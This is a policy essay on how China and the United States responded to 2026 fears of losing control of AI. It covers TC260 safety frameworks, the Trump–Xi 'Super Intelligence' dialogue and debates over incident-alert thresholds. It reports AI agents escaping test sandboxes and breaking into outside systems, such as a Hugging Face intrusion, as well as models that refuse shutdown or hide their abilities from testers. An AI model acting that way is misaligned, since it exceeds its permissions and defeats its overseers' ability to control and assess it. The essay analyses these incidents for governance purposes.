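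The two halves of the essay are consistent if a lead provides time to slow down safely, as Leopold Aschenbrenner also argued. Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what would happen if China and other adversaries didn't slow down too. From Beijing, the plan looks like an attempt to hold China back first and negotiate afterwards. The Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, accused him of this in an editorial, according to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU.* (2026). The complaint accurately describes the order he proposed, but it isn't a reason to think he made up the danger.

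### How officials described the 2026 incidents

Several times in 2026, AI agents under test reached outside systems without permission. The best-known cases involved American models, but in August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute. These cases showed that a model could ignore limits its testers had relied on, though none of the agents tried to take power from humanity.

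Chinese regulators treated the incidents as a technical warning. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a fuller version of the same Reuters report, says that on 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, called for particular vigilance about models that bypass test environments and attack real systems. In the 2026 framework, TC260 described such cases in a box on unintended behaviour, together with models that refused to shut down or hid their abilities from testers. It attributed the cases to industry reports and didn't name a company or country in the box.

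On 13 September, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could threaten China's critical infrastructure. A foreign intelligence service could use these models, so the danger exists even if AI has no aims of its own. His article fits well with the view of AI as a tool, except that the tool belongs to a rival.

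The Global Times used loss of control as an argument for including China. It said shutting China out of AI innovation would increase the risk for everyone, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. In milder terms, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for stronger safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control" and said no single country or company could find effective solutions alone.

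American officials were divided. Trump refused to slow down, blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that nothing else would matter if China took the lead. Members of Congress were more worried. Some called for new rules, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI, as Axios reported that September.

In the same weeks, Chinese officials spoke about losing control of AI more readily than the White House did, which reversed the usual contrast. The subject was easy for them because most of the embarrassing cases were American. They also had less to fear from agreeing that the risk was real, since China has few prominent AI pessimists outside government. If Trump had agreed, he would have conceded a point to people who wanted him to restrain American companies.

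### What the fear changed in China

TC260's frameworks aren't binding, but Sheehan and Singer think China will turn them into binding standards much faster than the United States would turn similar guidance into rules. Four months after the first framework, TC260 had drafted a list of the technical standards needed to carry it out. Some standards on labelling AI-generated content were in effect by October 2025, though labels don't help anyone keep control of a powerful model.

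In May 2026 China's Cyberspace Administration, economic planner and industry ministry issued joint guidelines on AI agents that named "operational loss of control" as a risk. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say. China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters would be the first of its kind in the world. If the standard comes into force and covers agents that evade their limits, it will be the clearest case of fear of losing control of AI producing a binding national rule in China.

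The government has moved more slowly on a general AI law. The State Council had been working on one since mid-2023, according to The Wire China. In August 2026 a senior Foreign Ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating its research into broader AI legislation, so the work was still at the research stage.

China has binding rules on AI services that imitate human interaction, which took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba were preparing to disable custom human-like agents before the deadline. But these rules address a different fear from losing control of AI. In the 2025 framework, TC260 had warned that users could become emotionally dependent on human-like AI, which would then shape their behaviour. A chatbot can do this while following every instruction it receives. The rules show that Beijing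 will make its largest companies withdraw popular products over a social risk, but it hasn't yet taken such visible action against the risk of AI escaping control.

Chinese support for open models is probably the best sign of Beijing's priorities. A developer can install a circuit breaker on a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can switch off every copy of a model that thousands of people have downloaded. TC260 acknowledged in 2026 that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer can't repair every copy. It also criticised closed models because outsiders can't inspect their safeguards. That criticism has some merit. Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to investigate an intrusion by OpenAI's agents in July, after more restricted American models had proved less useful. Still, a government that considered escape an urgent danger would presumably hesitate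 to let its companies give away their strongest models.

### What the fear changed in the United States

The American response has come mostly from companies. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI. OpenAI paused some of its training in August. In September, after further incidents, it stopped training its latest models, the Associated Press reported.

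The pauses are stronger evidence of fear than signatures on a statement, since a company that stops training loses time to its rivals. But fear of AI may not have been the only reason for them. OpenAI also had to worry about lawsuits, investigations and customers after its agents broke into another company's systems. A company that pauses voluntarily can also resume whenever it likes.

By the end of September 2026, the US federal government had not adopted a binding rule on loss of control of AI. The White House accord that the leaders of six technology companies signed that month was voluntary. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, goes further. It requires the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, which it defines to include a model evading the control of its developer or user. Neither the United States nor China has adopted the ban on superintelligence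 that the 2025 signers wanted.

### Human control or the Party's control

Sheehan and Singer describe one of the Party's fears as AI escaping "human—and therefore the party's—control". But a person can have full control of an AI that the Party doesn't control. For example, a chatbot that does exactly what its user asks would give an honest account of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown if the user requested one. A chatbot could also pass any political test while under nobody's control, for instance if it repeated every official slogan perfectly but copied itself to a server abroad without permission.

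TC260's 2024 security requirements for generative AI, which Wasil and Durgin quote, address both dangers. They tell providers to be careful with models able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify", and to suspend any user who makes three illegal or "unhealthy" inputs in a row, or five in a day. The instruction about users is far more precise than the one about models. Sheehan and Singer say China has written its binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content, and they don't expect this to change.

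So China's binding rules deal much better with the first chatbot than with the second. But the Party can be interested in control and still sincerely fear the second. A ruling party that tolerates no rival organisation has an obvious reason to worry about a machine that seeks power. Some measures serve both purposes. For example, TC260 proposed registering AI systems above a certain level of computing power, which would help officials find both dangerous and disobedient models.

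Americans also mix two fears. Amodei fears both that nobody will control advanced AI and that the Chinese government will. Better shutdown switches would ease the first fear but worsen the second, because he wants to prevent China from having a system that reliably obeys the Party. When officials in both countries agree that AI should stay under human control, they leave open who should control it.

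### Is the safety language just diplomacy?

Critics of Beijing can argue that its talk of safety is mainly meant to win influence abroad. China wants the United Nations to lead on AI governance, and the risk of losing control of AI gives it a good reason to demand a place in every discussion. TC260 said it wrote the first framework partly to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, and it published official English versions. In both 2024 and 2026, it listed foreign export controls among the safety risks of AI. A chip shortage isn't a safety risk in the ordinary sense, though it may be a serious problem for Chinese companies.

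TC260's AI safety frameworks seem to be written mostly for a Chinese audience. TC260 released the 2025 version during China's national cybersecurity week, not at the United Nations General Assembly a week later, where China promoted a different AI initiative. It launched the 2026 version at the same domestic event, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Diplomats can use a text written for Chinese engineers, but diplomacy alone doesn't explain why the frameworks include so much detail on data poisoning and software components.

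The Cyberspace Administration may also have a bureaucratic motive to keep adding to its list of AI risks, whether or not its leaders fear them. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the agency uses the framework's yearly updates to stay influential at home, while a new international organisation speaks for China abroad.

Emmie Hine, who studies AI policy in both countries, writes in *AI's Great Power Paradox* (Australian Institute of International Affairs) that China's cooperative language is probably a mix of conviction and diplomatic strategy. The same seems true of its safety language. The best evidence of conviction would be measures that burden Chinese companies and that foreigners barely notice. The mandatory standard for agents could be such a measure if it is strict enough.

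Chinese commentators make a similar charge against American companies. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research in Shenzhen, told the Global Times that describing AI as decisive for the future of civilisation makes an AI company look like strategic infrastructure and raises its valuation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke say that American companies have used the threat of unsafe Chinese AGI to argue against regulation at home. Amodei's essay is harder to explain this way, because he was asking for limits on his own industry. But a slowdown hurts a leading company less than one that is trying to catch up, especially if paired with tighter chip controls on Chinese competitors.

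China's Foreign Ministry dismissed Amodei's warning as fearmongering on 14 September 2026. On the same day, TC260 released the framework that warned about recursive self-improvement, which was also Amodei's first concern. Beijing disagreed with him mainly over chips and his description of China as a danger, and its regulators had just made the rest of his argument in the framework.

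## The September 2026 summit and the name "Super Intelligence"

Eleven days after China's regulators warned about recursive self-improvement, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ended a summit in Washington by agreeing to hold talks on the risks of AI. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, and China's State Council called them an AI dialogue. The American name comes from Trump's dislike of the word "AI" and does not reflect the familiar contrast between Americans who expect superintelligence and Chinese officials who see AI as a useful tool.

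### Two accounts of one agreement

The two governments had been working towards the talks since Trump's visit to Beijing in May. China's foreign ministry announced then, before the White House formally did, that the leaders had agreed to open a dialogue, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Officials held the first session as part of trade negotiations just before Xi's state visit in September, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

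The American text appeared late on 25 September in a fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The State Council published its English text the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Status | The two countries "established" a dialogue | The two sides agree "on the establishment" of one |
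| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To discuss "risks and benefits related to SI" | To discuss "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Hotline | A "communication channel for SI incidents" | A "communication channel for AI incidents" |

The sentences match so closely that officials almost certainly negotiated them together, and each side then put in its own name for the technology. The other differences are small. "Established" suggests that the dialogue is already set up, while the Chinese wording suggests that some of that work remains. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments seem to count the session before the summit as the first.

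The two governments differed more noticeably on whether they had agreed to the name. The White House said the leaders had decided to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The State Council then used "AI" when it described the agreement. Reuters reported that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of "super intelligence", a polite response that doesn't commit anyone in China to using the term.

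Trump told reporters on 20 November that Xi likes the term "Super Intelligence". Xi may have said so in private, but in the state news agency Xinhua's account of their meeting the day before, he talks about AI. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used the American name in a speech that month, the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网) put it in quotation marks in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) and still wrote "AI" when describing the risks.

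### How AI got a new name in Washington

Trump had complained about the word "AI" on social media before he used the name "super intelligence" at the United Nations in September. The term is much older, though ChinaTechNews.com credits him with coining it. Trump applied it to existing AI.

American officials adopted the name within days. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that the United States was committed to "diplomacy and dialogue on super intelligence" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). By early October the government-funded broadcaster VOA was calling Hugging Face an "SI platform", though very few of the models people share there are close to human ability.

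The State Council wrote "AI" wherever the White House wrote "SI", without changing the agreement's meaning, so the American name is not evidence that the White House believes in superintelligence. Some officials may believe that superintelligence is coming, but they would have to say so in words other than "SI".

The new usage does make the term ambiguous. In late November, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* used "SI" for the software that armies use to speed up decisions. The same article quotes a member of Congress, Yassamin Ansari, who wants to "ban artificial superintelligence". A reader who had learned the White House's vocabulary could think she wants to ban every chatbot, which is presumably not what she means. If the two governments ever want to discuss AI that far exceeds human abilities, American negotiators will need another word for it.

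### Racing at home, talking abroad

Throughout September, Trump used the race with China to argue against regulating AI. He dismissed fears that AI threatens human survival as a "sick conspiracy" meant to give China an advantage. By 14 September, Axios had reported that he thought the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when he agreed to the alert channel, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The day after the White House published its fact sheet, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, CBS News and the Associated Press reported.

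Chinese state media had accused Dario Amodei of spreading fear to help the United States. Both governments therefore treated much the same warning as a trick that would benefit the other.

Trump's main domestic measure was a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on 29 September with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but nobody can enforce it in court.

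On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. Choosing an intelligence chief suggests that Trump saw AI partly as a security matter. The force could become important if he gives it money and authority, but creating it doesn't by itself restrict any company.

The administration was just as firm about international rules. Kratsios wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected what he called "a globalist scheme of control". Stan reported that the United States had also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. China wants nearly the opposite, with more countries taking part. This disagreement about the talks would remain even if both sides used the same name for AI.

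Trump therefore used the race narrative selectively. He invoked it against rules for American companies and against international bodies, but not against talks with China. Someone who believes in the race can defend this. A rule that binds only American companies might make them lose their lead, while a hotline has almost no downside, and Washington and Moscow had one during the Cold War. But as with Biden's AI order, the race was probably more a justification for Trump's opposition to regulation than its cause.

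People also disagreed about why Washington wanted to talk. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators thought the Americans were afraid of losing, and pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries in July. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him room to approve talks. The leaders agreed to a dialogue in May, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the break-ins by AI agents that summer don't explain the decision to talk. They may explain why the first concrete result was an alert channel. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026) reported that before the summit Bessent had spoken of a hotline and of reaching a consensus on risks such as runaway agents.

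### Bessent's speech and the November talks

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the new dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". In July, Xi had also asked for AI to stay under human control.

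Bessent, who had warned in September against letting China take the lead, still believed the United States was in a race. He told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. He seems to regard competition and risk management as separate jobs that one government can do at the same time. Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, described the same approach in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), saying Washington appeared to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

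On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, which Chinese companies had been able to rent abroad. Three days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific summit. Xi asked for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

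Trump's remarks that week were mixed. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and called superintelligence "almost completely good", but added that "we have to watch it". Back in Washington on 20 November he told reporters, "Whoever wins SI wins," but also said that superintelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He did not say what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

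Trump had objected that guardrails would help China, but that concern doesn't apply to guardrails that bind China equally, so the promise of joint guardrails is less of a reversal than it looks. China could still gain an advantage by secretly ignoring them, so the promise means little until someone explains how each side would check that the other is complying. Trump also had domestic reasons to sound more cautious. KJZZ reported that growing technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and that voters from both parties had shown in the midterm elections that they opposed unlimited data-centre growth.

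Bessent then told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, and that AI alone should not authorise a major operation. This would go well beyond the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA found that no written statement from the talks includes it. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The article also raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. Bessent's account shows at most that the leaders share a principle.

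It's unclear whether the formal November round took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News, gave the date as 27 November without naming its source. A Caixin photo caption on 24 November still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month, so the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen apparently didn't count as that round. Neither government seems to have announced afterwards that the round happened or what its results were.

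Officials reported more quickly on the farming talks. A working group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's commerce ministry described the meeting the next day, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. No result from the AI round is public. The round may have been delayed, or officials may have met quietly because the subject was more sensitive.

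### What counts as an incident?

The alert channel is the most practical part of the September agreement, but the governments left most of it undefined. The White House didn't say what would count as an incident. It was also unclear what each side would tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, which is narrower but still doesn't settle which incidents qualify. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would. In mid-November, public statements still didn't cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but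 Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The most detailed agenda came from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster. People involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to discuss specific problems in November. The account's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* said the countries first had to agree on what makes a risk "major" and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. Then they could decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen to a side that fails to report.

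American experts have suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger was an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Chan expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Of the three invented cases below, probably only the second would divide them:

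| What happens | Triolo's trigger | Chan's trigger |
|---|---|---|
| An American AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's network and accidentally shuts it down | Alert | Alert |
| The agent enters a Chinese government website, reads some files and leaves | Alert | Probably no alert |
| An American lab finds that an unreleased model hides its abilities from testers | No alert | No alert |

The second case could be dangerous even though the agent damages nothing. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from an American network and might assume an American spy agency was behind it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that it's unclear how either government would currently assure the other that such an incident wasn't a deliberate attack. Chan's threshold would exclude some of the cases where a quick phone call could help most.

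Melanie Sisson of Brookings would presumably include the third case, since one of her two categories of incident is accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research. The other is deliberate attacks using AI. She thinks both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

Any threshold depends on the governments finding out in time. OpenAI reported that it discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Triolo therefore thinks that each country first needs a domestic system that requires big AI companies to report serious incidents. Audits and board committees, which the White House accord asks for, are useful but don't ensure that governments learn of such incidents. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could act first if the federal government was slow.

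It also matters which officials each country assigns. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch at the Geneva AI talks in May 2024, where the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials. In 2026 Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also lead the trade negotiations, ran the first session. They have the authority to make a deal, but they aren't the right people to judge in an emergency whether a strange intrusion came from a runaway AI agent. Tying AI to trade also means a dispute over chips could interrupt the AI talks.

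A shared list of incidents would be enough for the hospital and the website. An official who compares AI to electricity and one who expects it to seize power can both see that a hospital has lost its computers, without agreeing about AGI. The two September texts show that the governments can write down a common arrangement without agreeing on what to call the technology. Yuyuan Tantian's claim that cooperation is impossible unless both sides define major risk the same way seems too strong for cases like these.

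The hidden abilities are a harder case. Someone who sees AI only as a tool might treat them as a defect for the company to fix, while someone who fears losing control would want to hear about them more than almost anything else. China's cybersecurity standards committee listed such behaviour among the risks in its September framework, so Chinese regulators already have a category for it. But reporting it would tell a rival how advanced an unreleased model is. An official who thinks a lead of a few months is decisive has a strong reason to keep quiet, even if he is as worried about losing control as his Chinese counterpart. Triolo said that how long the channel lasts would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

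Joint guardrails would need more agreement than a hotline does. Two governments can use a hotline to report a break-in without agreeing on its cause, but they would find it much harder to limit how capable a model may become unless both thought the capability itself could be dangerous.
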